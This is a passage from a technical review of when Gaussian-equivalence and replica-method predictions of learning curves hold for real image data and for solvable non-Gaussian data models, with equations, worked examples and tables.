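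Pesce and colleagues built a strongly unequal mixture to show the difference. One cluster holds 80% of the data and has variance 0.1 along half the directions and 1.9 along the rest. The other cluster has these variances swapped. At $\alpha=2$, solving the equations gives $V=0.74$ for the large cluster and 3.85 for the small one. The training error is $0.5\,\delta$, exactly as for a single Gaussian, but the test error is $2.37\,\delta$ instead of $2\,\delta$. The fit is poor in the directions where the small cluster varies most, because the large cluster provides little information there.

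This error can go in only one direction. Training a least-squares fit on example $i$ shrinks its error by some factor $1/(1+V_i)$, and for any linearly independent features these factors average exactly $1-1/\alpha$. The test error is $\delta$ times the average of $1+V_i$, up to a difference of one training example. The average of a positive quantity is at least the reciprocal of the average of its reciprocal, so

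$$\text{test error}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta\,\alpha}{\alpha-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the Gaussian prediction. Least squares matches this prediction only when all examples are equally hard to fit, and does worse on any other data.

Pesce and colleagues found such a case in real images. They repeated the regression on greyscale CIFAR10 with three other feature maps: the raw pixels, orthogonal random projections, and wavelet scattering, which applies fixed filters at several scales. The training error matched the Gaussian formula perfectly, but the test error clearly deviated from it. The training result, which they present as support for their theorem, holds for any data because the fit reproduces a linear teacher exactly. Only the noise then contributes to the training error, and the fit removes $d$ of the noise's $n$ units of squared length.

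They attribute the deviation in the test error to unequal covariances, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. Differences in contrast between images would have a similar effect, because a high-contrast image lies further from the average and has a larger $V_i$. Random features remove much of this variation. With the sign activation, every image has a feature vector of length exactly $\sqrt d$, whatever its contrast.

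### A teacher that follows the clusters

Even with a single shared covariance, the simplification can fail if the teacher's direction overlaps with the cluster means. Pesce and colleagues solved the case of ridge regression on two equally common clouds with means $\pm\mu$ and identity covariance. Take $|\theta|^2=d$, and let $t=\theta\cdot\mu/\sqrt d$ be the average of the teacher's projection in the positive cloud. The test error is then

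$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\eta^2}\left[\delta+(1-\eta)^2\left(1-t^2\,\frac{|\mu|^2\eta^2+2\eta-1}{(1+|\mu|^2\eta)^2}\right)\right],$$

with

$$\eta=1+\tfrac12\Big(\alpha-1+\lambda-\sqrt{4\lambda+(\alpha-1+\lambda)^2}\Big).$$

The number $\eta$ is the share of the teacher's weights that the average fit recovers in directions unrelated to $\mu$. The training error is the same expression multiplied by $(1-\eta/\alpha)^2$. When $t=0$, both errors equal those for a single cloud with identity covariance.

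In simulations with 500 features, $\alpha=1.2$ and $\lambda=0.7$, Pesce and colleagues gradually turned the teacher towards $\mu$. The training errors followed the mixture formula and moved away from the single-cloud prediction. The same happened for logistic regression on sign labels. They conclude that even a small correlation between the teacher and $\mu$ breaks the equivalence.

For ridge regression, the error's deviation from the single-cloud prediction depends on $t^2$, where $t$ is the overlap between the teacher and $\mu$, so a small correlation has very little effect. At these settings, $\eta=\tfrac12$. With $|\mu|=1$ and no label noise, the error is 11% below the prediction for a teacher pointing exactly along $\mu$, but an overlap of $t=0.3$ changes it by only 1%. With a strong enough penalty, the correlated teacher's error is instead higher than predicted, which happens for $|\mu|=1$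 once $\eta$ falls below 0.41.

The comparison also uses a single Gaussian cloud whose covariance, $I$, does not match the data. Two clouds at $\pm\mu$ have a pooled covariance of $I+\mu\mu^\top$. Assuming their conjecture holds, Yaakoubi and colleagues derive that the test error of ridge regression with a noisy linear teacher depends only on the overall mean and covariance. Substituting $I+\mu\mu^\top$ into the single-Gaussian equations gives exactly the formula above. For ridge regression, the single-Gaussian prediction therefore fails because it ignores the variance that the means create, and using a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data corrects it.

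Matching the covariance does not offer the same guarantee for sign labels and the logistic loss. Suppose the means lie 2 units from the origin and the teacher points along them. About 6% of the mixture lies within half a unit of the teacher's boundary, where labels are hard to learn, compared with about 18% of the matched Gaussian cloud.

With a vanishing penalty and $\alpha>1$, $\eta$ equals 1 and the correction disappears for every $t$, again because least squares recovers any linear teacher apart from noise. Pesce and colleagues extend this result to any number of equally common clusters with a shared covariance.

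Pesce and colleagues also show how a fitted teacher can hide a correlation. An interpolating teacher is a weight vector that reproduces every label in a data set with fewer examples than features. Suppose the original labels are the projections of the inputs on $\mu$, with $|\mu|=1$. With ten features per example, the interpolating teacher with the smallest norm has an overlap of 0.18 with $\mu$, compared with 1 for the original teacher. The rest of its weight lies in directions specific to the examples it was fitted on. At the same $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, the relative error of the single-cloud prediction falls to 18% of its original value. They offer this as a reason earlier Gaussian predictions could succeed with a teacher fitted to real labels.

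### What random labels leave untested

The score formula of Yaakoubi and colleagues explains why random labels suit the theory. Any non-Gaussian part of a score comes from the weights averaged over training sets. With coin-flip labels and a symmetric loss, these average weights are zero, so the non-Gaussian part vanishes. With a random teacher, they follow a direction chosen independently of the images, and a projection onto such a direction usually sums many small contributions. With the data set's own labels, they follow the differences between the classes.

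Clumps, gaps and unequal shapes in the data are most likely to matter in the differences between classes. With random labels, using those differences doesn't help a classifier, so a match with the Gaussian prediction is weak evidence about ordinary classification. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) reports that on Fashion-MNIST with its own labels, whether Gaussian stand-ins work depends on which classes the classifier has to separate.

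## Real images with their own labels

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with their own labels, the equations still predict the squared error of ridge regression well. Their predictions of classification error are less reliable. The accuracy of these predictions depends on whether the model gives each class its own Gaussian distribution and on which classes the classifier has to separate.

### From a data set to a predicted curve

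To predict a learning curve for MNIST, researchers sort the ten digits into two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, apply the feature map to all 70,000 images and compute the means and covariances of the features. They put these into the equations with the loss, the penalty and the sample ratio, and solve for a range of $n$ to get the predicted curve. For the measured curve, they draw $n$ images at random, train a classifier on them, record its errors and average over several draws. The prediction has no free parameter to tune to the measured curve.

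The mixture model needs the mean, covariance and share of each class, all of which can be computed from the data set. The single-Gaussian model needs the covariance of the pooled data and a teacher that reproduces every label, but real images do not come with a teacher. No weighted sum of the 784 pixels equals the label for all 70,000 digits, so the teacher needs a richer feature map than the pixels. Infinitely many combinations of feature map and weight vector would reproduce the labels.

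Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues proved that the choice makes no difference if the teacher is linear. The equations contain the teacher only through the variance $\tau$ of its projection $\nu$ and the covariance $c$ between $\nu$ and the classifier's features. A linear teacher that fits the data has $\nu=y$ on every image, so

$$\tau=\frac1{n_{\text{tot}}}\sum_i y_i^2,\qquad c=\frac1{n_{\text{tot}}}\sum_i y_i\,x_i,$$

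where $n_{\text{tot}}$ is the size of the whole data set and the features $x_i$ have mean zero. Every such teacher gives the same $\tau$ and $c$, and therefore the same prediction, so nobody has to construct one. With labels $\pm1$, $\tau$ is 1. If the two classes are equally common, $c$ is half the difference between their means.

The theorem does not extend to a sign teacher, because the label then determines only the sign of $\nu$. Projections that agree in sign on every image can have different covariances with the features, which lead to different predictions.

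### Ridge regression on digits and clothing

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues first used ridge regression, with a penalty of 0.01, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They tried the raw pixels, 1,953 random features made with the error function, and the wavelet scattering transform, which also gives 1,953 features. The fourth case was the kernel that random features approach as their number goes to infinity. Because its covariance is infinite in size, they approximated it with 39,060 random features. The measured errors, averaged over ten runs, followed the predicted curves in all four cases, and the equations correctly predicted the location of the double descent peak.

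For their second test, which used learned features, they trained a three-layer network on the full Fashion-MNIST data set to separate clothing worn above the waist from clothing worn below it. At several stages of training, they removed the network's last layer and fitted a ridge regression with a penalty of $10^{-5}$ to the remaining 2,352 features. The predictions again matched the experiments very well. The errors are probably lower than they would be on new clothing, because the network was trained on every image and label. The comparison is still fair, though, because the equations use the same features. For both data sets, the paper shows the agreement only in plots and doesn't measure it numerically.

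Training also changed the shape of the data. Before training, the 2,352 features varied in every direction, but after 200 passes they varied in only 380. With a vanishing penalty, the single-Gaussian equations give

$$V=\frac{r}{n-r}\qquad\text{for } n>r,$$

where $r$ is the number of directions in which the features vary. The peak should therefore move from 2,352 training images to about 380 as the network trains.

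The predicted test error in the same range is also simple. As a mean squared error, it is

$$\frac{n}{n-r}\,E_0,\qquad E_0=1-\sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{\sigma_i},$$

where the sum runs over the directions with non-zero variance. $E_0$ is the error that remains after fitting the whole data set by least squares. Past the peak, then, the equations take a single number from the labels, and a match there mainly confirms the factor $n/(n-r)$. Below the peak, or with a sizeable penalty, the prediction depends on the full lists of $\sigma_i$ and $c_i$, so agreement there is stronger evidence.

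### Why the square loss is forgiving

Ridge regression has an explicit solution. The weights are

$$w=(S+\lambda I)^{-1}t,\qquad S=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top,\qquad t=\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,$$

and the mean squared error on fresh data is

$$1-\frac{2\,w\cdot c}{\sqrt d}+\frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{d},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the pooled data. For a given training set, this error depends on the distribution of new images only through $c$ and $\Sigma$. That is exact for any data, Gaussian or not.

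The training set enters through $S$ and $t$. The Gaussian assumption matters here because $S$, a random matrix, must behave as it would for Gaussian features. Random matrix theory gives good reasons to expect this. For instance, when the features are independent with equal variance, the eigenvalues of $S$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law for any feature distribution whose tails meet mild conditions. The test error also involves products of $\Sigma$ with functions of $S$, and similar theorems cover these when the features are linear combinations of independent random variables. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation. Image features do not satisfy the conditions of the simplest theorems.

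The Gaussian prediction can also fail for the square loss. Pesce and colleagues' least-squares fits to CIFAR10 pixels and scattering features deviated from it, possibly because photographs differ in contrast. Handwritten digits probably vary less in contrast, which may be why fits with the same two feature maps showed no visible deviation on MNIST.

### When the training set approaches the whole data set

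Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues found that the predicted and measured learning curves diverge when $n$ gets close to $n_{\text{tot}}$. Their example separates the digits 8 and 9 with a neural tangent kernel, which compares two images through the derivatives of a network's output with respect to all its weights. As $n$ approached the total of 7,000 images, the predicted error fell to zero, while the measured error levelled off. For even versus odd digits, estimating the covariances from fewer images also worsened the match over a fixed range of $n$.

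The reason is that the equations treat the 7,000 images as the entire population. A kernel with more features than images can fit all 7,000 labels exactly, so in this population the label is a noiseless linear function of features that vary in at most 7,000 directions. 7,000 Gaussian examples are therefore enough to determine the function. Real images aren't limited to a fixed set, because a new 8 differs from all the earlier ones.

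The problem is obvious when the labels are coin flips. Suppose the kernel's features vary equally in $n_{\text{tot}}$ directions and the penalty tends to zero. The predicted mean squared error is then $1-n/n_{\text{tot}}$, which reaches zero at $n=n_{\text{tot}}$, even though coin flips are unpredictable.

The same effect is present but small when there are fewer features than images. If the unexplained part of the label behaves like noise, the estimate of $E_0$ is too low by a fraction $d/n_{\text{tot}}$. For 70,000 images, this fraction is 1.1% with the 784 raw pixels and 2.8% with 1,953 random features.

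Including the training images when measuring the test error can hide part of the discrepancy. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues did this in their ridge experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, computing the error on the whole data set, including the $n$ training images. In the coin-flip example, an interpolating fit has an error of 0 on the training images and 1 on the others, so its average error over the whole set is $1-n/n_{\text{tot}}$, which equals the misleading prediction. The effect is minor when $n$ is a small fraction of 70,000.

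### Features from networks trained on ImageNet

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) provides a harder test of predictions for the square loss because it uses much larger networks. These are residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, with 18 to 101 layers. Some had random weights and others had been trained on ImageNet. The features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each of its weights, evaluated at the network's actual weights, and they far outnumber the training images. The classification tasks ranged from Fashion-MNIST to 102 kinds of flowers.

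Ridge regression on these features comes fairly close to the accuracy of the full network. The table gives the test classification error of three ways to adapt an ImageNet network to a new task.

| Data set and network | Retraining the whole network | Regression on derivative features | Regression on last-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 18 layers | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
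| Flowers-102, 50 layers | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101, 101 layers | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

Several common methods fail to predict the squared error of these regressions. Many classical bounds grow with the length of the weight vector divided by $\sqrt n$. On Fashion-MNIST with a random 18-layer network, Wei and colleagues found that this quantity increased with $n$ while the test error fell, so the bounds get the direction of the curve wrong. The single-Gaussian formula requires the true covariance, but the estimated eigenvalues of a 34-layer network's features on CIFAR-100 were still changing as the researchers added images.

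An older method called generalised cross-validation avoids the true covariance. It estimates the test error from the training error alone:

$$\text{test error}\approx\text{training error}\times\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+g_i}\Big)^{-2},$$

where $g_1,\dots,g_n$ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $G=XX^\top/d$ of the training images. This is the relation $\text{test}=(1+V)^2\times\text{training}$ from the replica equations, with $V$ measured on the training set. The differences between labels and training scores are $\lambda(G+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, and the $i$th diagonal entry of $\lambda(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is the factor by which training on example $i$ shrinks its error. The bracket is the average of these factors. If it equals 0.5, the test error is four times the training error, as in the worked example with $V=1$.

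Wei and colleagues found the estimate accurate over a wide range of training set sizes and penalties, for both random and trained networks. They also proved that it converges to the true error whenever the empirical covariance follows a deterministic limit closely enough, which does not require Gaussian features. This supports the view that the square loss requires little of the data beyond random-matrix behaviour. However, the estimate applies only to squared error and only at the size of the training set used.

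Their analysis also explains why features from a trained network work better than random ones. The eigenvalues of the trained features fall off more slowly, which by itself would make learning harder. But the labels align better with the high-variance directions, which outweighs the slower decay. In the single-Gaussian equations, the $\sigma_i$ describe the eigenvalue decay and the $c_i$ describe the alignment, so a theory based on the eigenvalues alone would rank the two kinds of features in the wrong order.

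### The same fits, judged by their mistakes

Taking the sign of a ridge regression's score turns it into a classifier. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues did this for even and odd MNIST digits at a penalty of 0.01. The predicted classification error did not match the measured one, although the equations had predicted the squared error well for the same training procedure.

The two errors use different information about the scores. Suppose the classes are equally common, and let $q=m/\sqrt Q$ be the correlation between label and score. The single-Gaussian model turns it into a classification error of $\arccos(q)/\pi$. If instead the scores within each class are Gaussian with the same spread, their means are $\pm m$ and their variance is $Q-m^2$, so the error is

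$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{q}{\sqrt{1-q^2}}\right).$$

| Correlation $q$ | Lowest squared error | One cloud | One cloud per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.56 | 26.8% | 18.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 14.4% | 1.9% |

The table gives the squared error at the best overall scale of the scores. The one-cloud formula always gives the higher classification error, and the gap grows as the classifier improves. At a correlation of 0.9 the two predictions differ by a factor of seven, even though both models have the same squared error. As in the worked example, the difference comes from the many inputs that lie close to the teacher's boundary in the single-cloud model.

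### Logistic regression on photographs

The single-Gaussian model also fails when the loss is logistic. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the 1,024 grey pixels of CIFAR10 photographs, labelled as animals or not, with a penalty of 0.01. They estimated the covariances from the full data set and assumed a sign teacher. The measured learning curves did not match the predictions. At 2,048 training images, a histogram of the scores differed from the predicted Gaussian, mainly in the tails. The theory had matched the results for generated greyscale images labelled by a network.

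Many sign teachers reproduce the same labels, so Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues ask whether a different one would give the right learning curve. It might, but it could not correct the predicted histogram of scores on new images, because the model assumes Gaussian features, which make those scores Gaussian for any teacher.

The labels are another difficulty. Six of the ten CIFAR10 classes are animals, but a sign teacher always labels half of centred Gaussian inputs positive. Unless the classes are balanced first, the model has the wrong class proportions, and its classifier has no offset to correct for them. This makes it hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the shape of the image distribution and how much from the teacher.

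### One Gaussian for each class

The mixture model does not require a teacher. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues applied it to logistic regression on two tasks: even against odd digits in MNIST, with a penalty of 0.05, and clothes against accessories in Fashion-MNIST, with a penalty of 1. They modelled each class as one Gaussian cloud with the measured mean and covariance. They trained the classifier on $n$ images and tested it on the rest.

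Each plot compares the predicted curve, the errors on real images and the errors on synthetic data drawn from the fitted mixture. Comparing the prediction with the synthetic results tests whether the number of features is large enough for the equations to apply, so any gap between the synthetic and real results must come from the images not being Gaussian. All three agreed well, for both the training loss and the test error. They also agreed when random features replaced the pixels, at several ratios of features to pixels. As in the ridge experiments, the plots are the only evidence, and "good agreement" is a judgement by eye.

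Classifying digits as even or odd allows the closest comparison between the two models. On this task, one cloud gave the wrong classification error for ridge regression, while two clouds gave approximately the right one for logistic regression. The two cases also differ in loss and penalty, but the comparison suggests that giving each class its own mean and covariance accounts for most of the improvement.

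The penalty may have helped as well. For small scores, the logistic loss is close to a parabola:

$$\ln(1+e^{-ys})\approx\ln2-\frac{ys}2+\frac{s^2}8=\frac{(s-2y)^2}{8}+\text{constant}.$$

This approximation is a quarter of the square loss with labels $\pm2$. It is off by 0.005 at a score of 1, but by 0.27 at a score of 3 on the correct side. A strong penalty keeps the scores small, so the weights are close to those of a ridge regression, which depend on second moments. With a weaker penalty, the loss depends on more of the distribution than its second moments.

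Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues also varied the penalty at a fixed number of training images. On both data sets, a finite penalty gave the lowest test error. An infinitely strong penalty is best when the two classes form equal round clouds, but real classes have different covariances and are not round.

They describe estimating the class means and covariances from the training set in one place and from the real data set in another, so it is unclear which they used. The choice would matter for small $n$. A few hundred images cannot span 784 dimensions, so the difference between the two class means would have a component along which neither estimated class distribution varies. The fitted mixture would then be perfectly separable, and the predicted error would be much too low. A good match at small $n$ is therefore plausible only if the estimates came from many more images.

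### Threes and sixes against fours and sevens

A more recent MNIST test gave the opposite result. Yaakoubi and colleagues put the digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other, and trained on raw pixels. The histograms of the scores were clearly not Gaussian. Training on Gaussian data with matching mean and covariance gave substantially different performance from training on the real digits, as did a calculation that kept the real data but assumed Gaussian scores. The group's own formula, which keeps the non-Gaussian part of the score, followed the measurements.

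Whether this contradicts the earlier success depends on how they built the Gaussian data. They describe matching the mean and covariance but don't specify whether they did so within each class or for the pooled data. Their general definition of performance universality uses one overall mean and covariance, but their formulas for several classes use a separate mean and covariance for each class, and the histograms show the two classes separately.

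If they matched the pooled data, there is no conflict, because a single cloud had already failed on the even and odd digits. If they matched each class, the result is a counterexample to conditional Gaussian equivalence on MNIST. It would still not refute the two-cloud fits of Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues, because the digits are different and the loss and penalty may be too.

The choice of digits could easily matter. Suppose the scores of a class have standard deviation 1 and an average 2 units from the decision boundary. If the scores were Gaussian, the error would be 2.3%. Now suppose the class consists of two equally common digits, each with Gaussian scores, one averaging $a$ above the class average and the other $a$ below it. The standard deviation of the whole class is still 1.

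| Distance $a$ | Spread within each digit | True error | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1% | 2.3% |

At $a=0.5$ the class is a mixture of two digits, but its error is almost the same as for a Gaussian. At $a=0.8$ its scores have two peaks, and the predicted error is twice the actual error. A class of five digits can also form clumps, but their scores are more likely to overlap and fill the gaps. Two clumps of equal size are about as far from Gaussian as possible. The even-odd task may therefore be an easy case for the two-cloud model, while the task with two digits per class may be a hard one.

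Running both tasks with the same loss and penalty, and with Gaussian data matched to each class, would settle the question. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each digit would show how much of any failure comes from the data's clustering by digit. Dandi and colleagues took this approach with generated images of clothing, and a mixture of ten Gaussians reproduced the errors on a two-class task.

### How Gaussian pretrained features are

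Classes might be closer to Gaussian in the feature space of a large pretrained network than in pixel space. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, report that every class of CIFAR10 and ImageNet passed a standard test of normality in their feature space. They wanted to build classifiers that provably resist small changes to the image, and such guarantees are easier to derive for Gaussian classes.

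This result is weak evidence about ordinary pretrained features, because the researchers trained their features to form Gaussian classes. They kept a pretrained image encoder fixed and added new layers that output 128 features. The training loss rewarded classes spread equally in all directions, and for ImageNet it also penalised the distance between each class and a Gaussian. The features passed the test, so this training worked, at least by the test's standard.

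That standard, Mardia's test, can also miss non-Gaussianity along a single direction, which is what matters most for a linear classifier. The test combines all directions into one measure of skewness and one of kurtosis. For 128 Gaussian features, the expected kurtosis is $128\times130=16{,}640$. If one direction took only the values $+1$ and $-1$, which is far from Gaussian, the expected kurtosis would fall by 2 and the skewness would stay at zero. With the 6,000 images of a CIFAR10 class, the statistical error of the kurtosis is about 4.7, so the test would almost certainly miss this direction, even though training could pick out exactly that one. A histogram of the scores along the trained weights is a more relevant check.

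Emmanouilidis and colleagues also use a general inequality. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is at most $\varepsilon$, then the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. This bound guarantees the error of a fixed classifier to within one percentage point only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.0002. A learning curve also depends on the training set, and the divergences of independent examples add up. With 1,000 training examples and the same $\varepsilon$ for each, the bound allows a difference of about 32 percentage points. Closeness of the full distributions therefore could not guarantee the agreement on MNIST, which must come from averaging over many features.

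### The cost of estimating the covariances

The predictions for real images use far more data than the classifiers they describe. A curve for a few thousand training digits relies on moments from as many as 70,000. Anyone with that many labelled images can measure the same curve by training on small subsets and testing on the rest, so the equations don't save any labelling. On real data, they are mainly useful for explaining a learning curve, by showing which properties of the features determine it.

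Dividing the data into more clouds leaves fewer images for estimating each cloud's covariance, so the estimates are noisier. If the 784 pixels were uncorrelated with variance 1, the true eigenvalues would all be 1, but estimates from 70,000 images would range from 0.80 to 1.22. Estimates from the 7,000 images of a single digit would range from 0.44 to 1.78. A mixture with one cloud per digit may therefore describe the images better but still give worse predictions. The noise matters less for real images, because their eigenvalues fall off quickly and a ridge penalty makes the smallest ones less important.

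Unlabelled images can help estimate the pooled covariance in the single-Gaussian model, but estimating $c$ requires labels. With 2,000 labelled images and 784 pixels, the estimate of $\sum_ic_i^2/\sigma_i$ would be about 0.39 even for coin-flip labels, although the true value is zero. The equations would then predict that a linear rule can explain 39% of the variance in those labels.

Another approach is to leave out the Gaussian model of the data altogether. Takahashi (2025), in *Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models*, applies the replica method with a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of the weights instead of the features. The average over the data stays in the equations, and a sample of $n_0$ real examples replaces it. For ridge regression, each example then has its own sensitivity:

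$$V(x)=\frac1d\,x^\top\Big(\lambda I+\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{x'x'^\top}{1+V(x')}\Big]\Big)^{-1}x,$$

where the average is over the sample of examples $x'$. If $V(x)$ is the same for every example, this reduces to the single-Gaussian equation. Otherwise it allows for differences in contrast and similar effects, which the Gaussian formula ignores and which may have caused its errors on CIFAR10.

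Takahashi tested the method on a regression task, predicting songs' release years from 90 audio features. With the average taken over about 100,000 songs, the predictions were accurate if they accounted for correlations between features. They were unreliable with about 500 songs but almost exact with about 2,000. The method also predicted the error for training sets much larger than the sample used for the average, which subsampling cannot do.

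That is roughly 22 examples per feature. If images required the same ratio, the 784 pixels of MNIST would need about 17,000 images, and the 2,352 learned features of the clothing network would need about 52,000. The derivative features of a residual network would need far more images than any of these data sets contains. The song experiment covers only the square loss, so it does not show whether the method can predict classification errors on images.

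## Solvable data models where means and covariances are not enough

When a prediction fails on real images, contrast, clustering and the choice of teacher can all contribute at once. Theorists have therefore built solvable models of artificial data that depart from a Gaussian in one known way. In each of the four models below, Gaussian data with the same means and covariances can give the wrong test error, in one case by a factor of forty.

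### Points with random variances

Adomaityte and colleagues generate each example as

$$x=y\mu+\sqrt\Delta\,z,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $\Delta$ is a positive random number, drawn afresh for every example. A constant $\Delta$ gives the round clouds of the worked example. A random $\Delta$ stretches or shrinks all the features of an example together, much as contrast does in a photograph.

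The main choice for the density of $\Delta$ is proportional to $\Delta^{-a-1}e^{-c/\Delta}$, which gives the clouds power-law tails. The tails get heavier as $a$ falls, and for $a\le1$ the covariance is infinite. Setting $c=a-1$ makes the covariance the identity for every $a>1$, so one can vary the tails without changing the means or covariances. The clouds approach Gaussians as $a$ grows.

Given $\Delta$, the score is Gaussian. The replica calculation therefore goes through with one extra average. With $q=|w|^2/d$, the variance of a score becomes $q\Delta$ and its sensitivity becomes $v\Delta$:

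$$\omega_k=m_k+b+\sqrt{q\Delta}\,\xi,\qquad h_k=\operatorname{prox}_{v\Delta\ell}(\omega_k),\qquad f_k=\frac{h_k-\omega_k}{v\Delta}.$$

The loss equations average over the class $k$, $\xi$ and $\Delta$:

$$\hat m_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E[f_k],\qquad\hat q=\alpha\,\mathbb E[\Delta f_k^2],\qquad\hat v=-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt q}\,\mathbb E[\sqrt\Delta\,f_k\,\xi].$$

The penalty equations are the same as for round clouds of variance 1.

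For the square loss with a vanishing ridge penalty and $\alpha>1$, the equation for $v$ reduces to

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1{1+v\Delta}\Big]=1-\frac1\alpha,$$

which depends on the whole distribution of $\Delta$ and not just its mean. Take $\alpha=2$, $|\mu|=1$ and let $\Delta$ be 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean is $\tfrac12$, so the class means and covariances are those of the worked example. The equations now give $v=\tfrac{10}3$, $m=\tfrac{10}{13}$ and $q=1.76$.

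| | Variance always 0.5 | Variance 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.083 | 0.058 |
| Mean squared error on new data | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Test error | 18.6% | 15.2% |

The squared error goes up while the number of mistakes goes down. A point with a large variance can have a very large squared error but counts as only one mistake, and points with a small variance are easy to classify.

Adomaityte and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 features closely matched their equations for both the square and the logistic loss. At a fixed covariance, the Gaussian clouds had the highest test error. The researchers explain this by the typical distance of a point from its cloud's centre, which for $a=2$ is 11% shorter than for a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance.

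Heavier tails do not always make classification easier, though. Suppose the classifier is aligned with $\mu$. It misclassifies 0.08% of points when the variance is always 0.1, but 0.46% when the variance is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability. When mistakes are rare, nearly all of them come from the points with the largest variance.

Random variances also change the best ridge penalty. For two balanced Gaussian clouds, an infinitely strong penalty is best, but at $a=2$ Adomaityte and colleagues found a finite optimum that depends on $\alpha$. As with two clouds of unequal width, a finite penalty reduces the influence of the points with the largest variances. The benefit can be tiny, as in the example with variances 0.1 and 0.9, where the test error is 8.73% at $\lambda=10$ and 8.76% as $\lambda\to\infty$.

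The separability threshold also changes. For balanced clouds, the earlier formula still applies if we replace $s$ with $1/\sqrt\Delta$ and take the expectation over $\Delta$ as well. It gives a threshold of about 6.7 for constant variance and 7.6 for mixed variance.

Some results do not depend on the tails. The square loss still has its peak at $\alpha=1$. Two clouds still behave like a single cloud at the origin if the labels come from a teacher uncorrelated with the cluster means, and the loss and teacher are symmetric. With coin-flip labels and a vanishing penalty, the square training loss keeps its usual value even when the covariance is infinite, but the training error depends on the distribution of $\Delta$.

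Adomaityte and colleagues see the choice of that distribution as the main obstacle to using the model on real data. The distribution is easy to measure for round clouds, because $|x-y\mu|^2/d$ is close to $\Delta$ for each example when $d$ is large. Image features have very unequal variances, so a few directions dominate this length and it gives little information about the others. Takahashi's method avoids the problem by giving every real example its own sensitivity $V(x)$, which reduces to $v\Delta$ for round clouds.

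### Mixtures of independent factors

In the heavy-tailed model, every direction is non-Gaussian. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, by Mai and Liao, covers data in which only a few directions may matter. Each example is a sum of $d$ independent factors,

$$x=\sum_{k=1}^d z_kv_k,\qquad z_k=ys_k+e_k,$$

where the $v_k$ are fixed vectors and the $e_k$ are independent noises with mean 0, variance 1 and a symmetric distribution. A small, fixed number of factors are informative, with $s_k>0$. The others have $s_k=0$ and are pure noise. The two classes have means $\pm\mu$, with $\mu=\sum_ks_kv_k$, and share the covariance $\Sigma=\sum_kv_kv_k^\top$. If every $e_k$ is Gaussian, this is an ordinary Gaussian mixture.

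The score of a fresh example is

$$\omega=ym+\sum_{k\text{ informative}}\psi_k\,e_k+\sigma\xi,\qquad m=\sum_ks_k\psi_k.$$

The noise factors contribute only to the Gaussian term $\sigma\xi$, because the classifier spreads its weight over very many of them. The informative factors keep their own distributions, and the classifier uses each one with strength $\psi_k=\bar w\cdot v_k/\sqrt d$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the trained weights over training sets.

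In the notation of the earlier equations, with $h=\operatorname{prox}_{V\ell}(\omega)$, $f=(h-\omega)/V$ and $S=(\lambda I+\hat V\Sigma)^{-1}$, the system is

$$\frac{\bar w}{\sqrt d}=S\Big(\hat m\mu+\sum_{k\text{ informative}}\hat c_kv_k\Big),\qquad\hat m=\alpha\,\mathbb E[yf],\qquad\hat c_k=\alpha\,\mathbb E[e_kf]+\hat V\psi_k,$$

$$\hat V=-\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega}\Big],\qquad V=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma S),\qquad\sigma^2=\frac{\alpha\,\mathbb E[f^2]}d\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma S\Sigma S).$$

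Non-Gaussian factors change the distribution of $\omega$ in every average and make the numbers $\hat c_k$ non-zero. For a Gaussian factor, integration by parts gives $\alpha\,\mathbb E[e_kf]=-\hat V\psi_k$, so $\hat c_k=0$. If all the factors are Gaussian, the average weights point along $S\mu$, as in the Gaussian mixture. Non-zero $\hat c_k$ turn the weights towards or away from individual factors.

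Multiplying the first equation by $\lambda I+\hat V\Sigma$ cancels the terms in $\hat V$ and leaves

$$\lambda\frac{\bar w}{\sqrt d}=\alpha\sum_{k\text{ informative}}\mathbb E[z_kf]\,v_k.$$

The average weights take the values at which the gradient of the penalty cancels the average gradient of the loss over the examples, and this average loss gradient depends on the exact distribution of each informative factor.

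Mai and Liao prove that the training and test errors match those of the Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariance if and only if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. The noise factors can have any symmetric distribution with a bounded fourth moment. In simulations with 600 examples and 200 features, making all the noise factors uniform left the distribution of the scores unchanged, but making the single informative factor uniform changed it.

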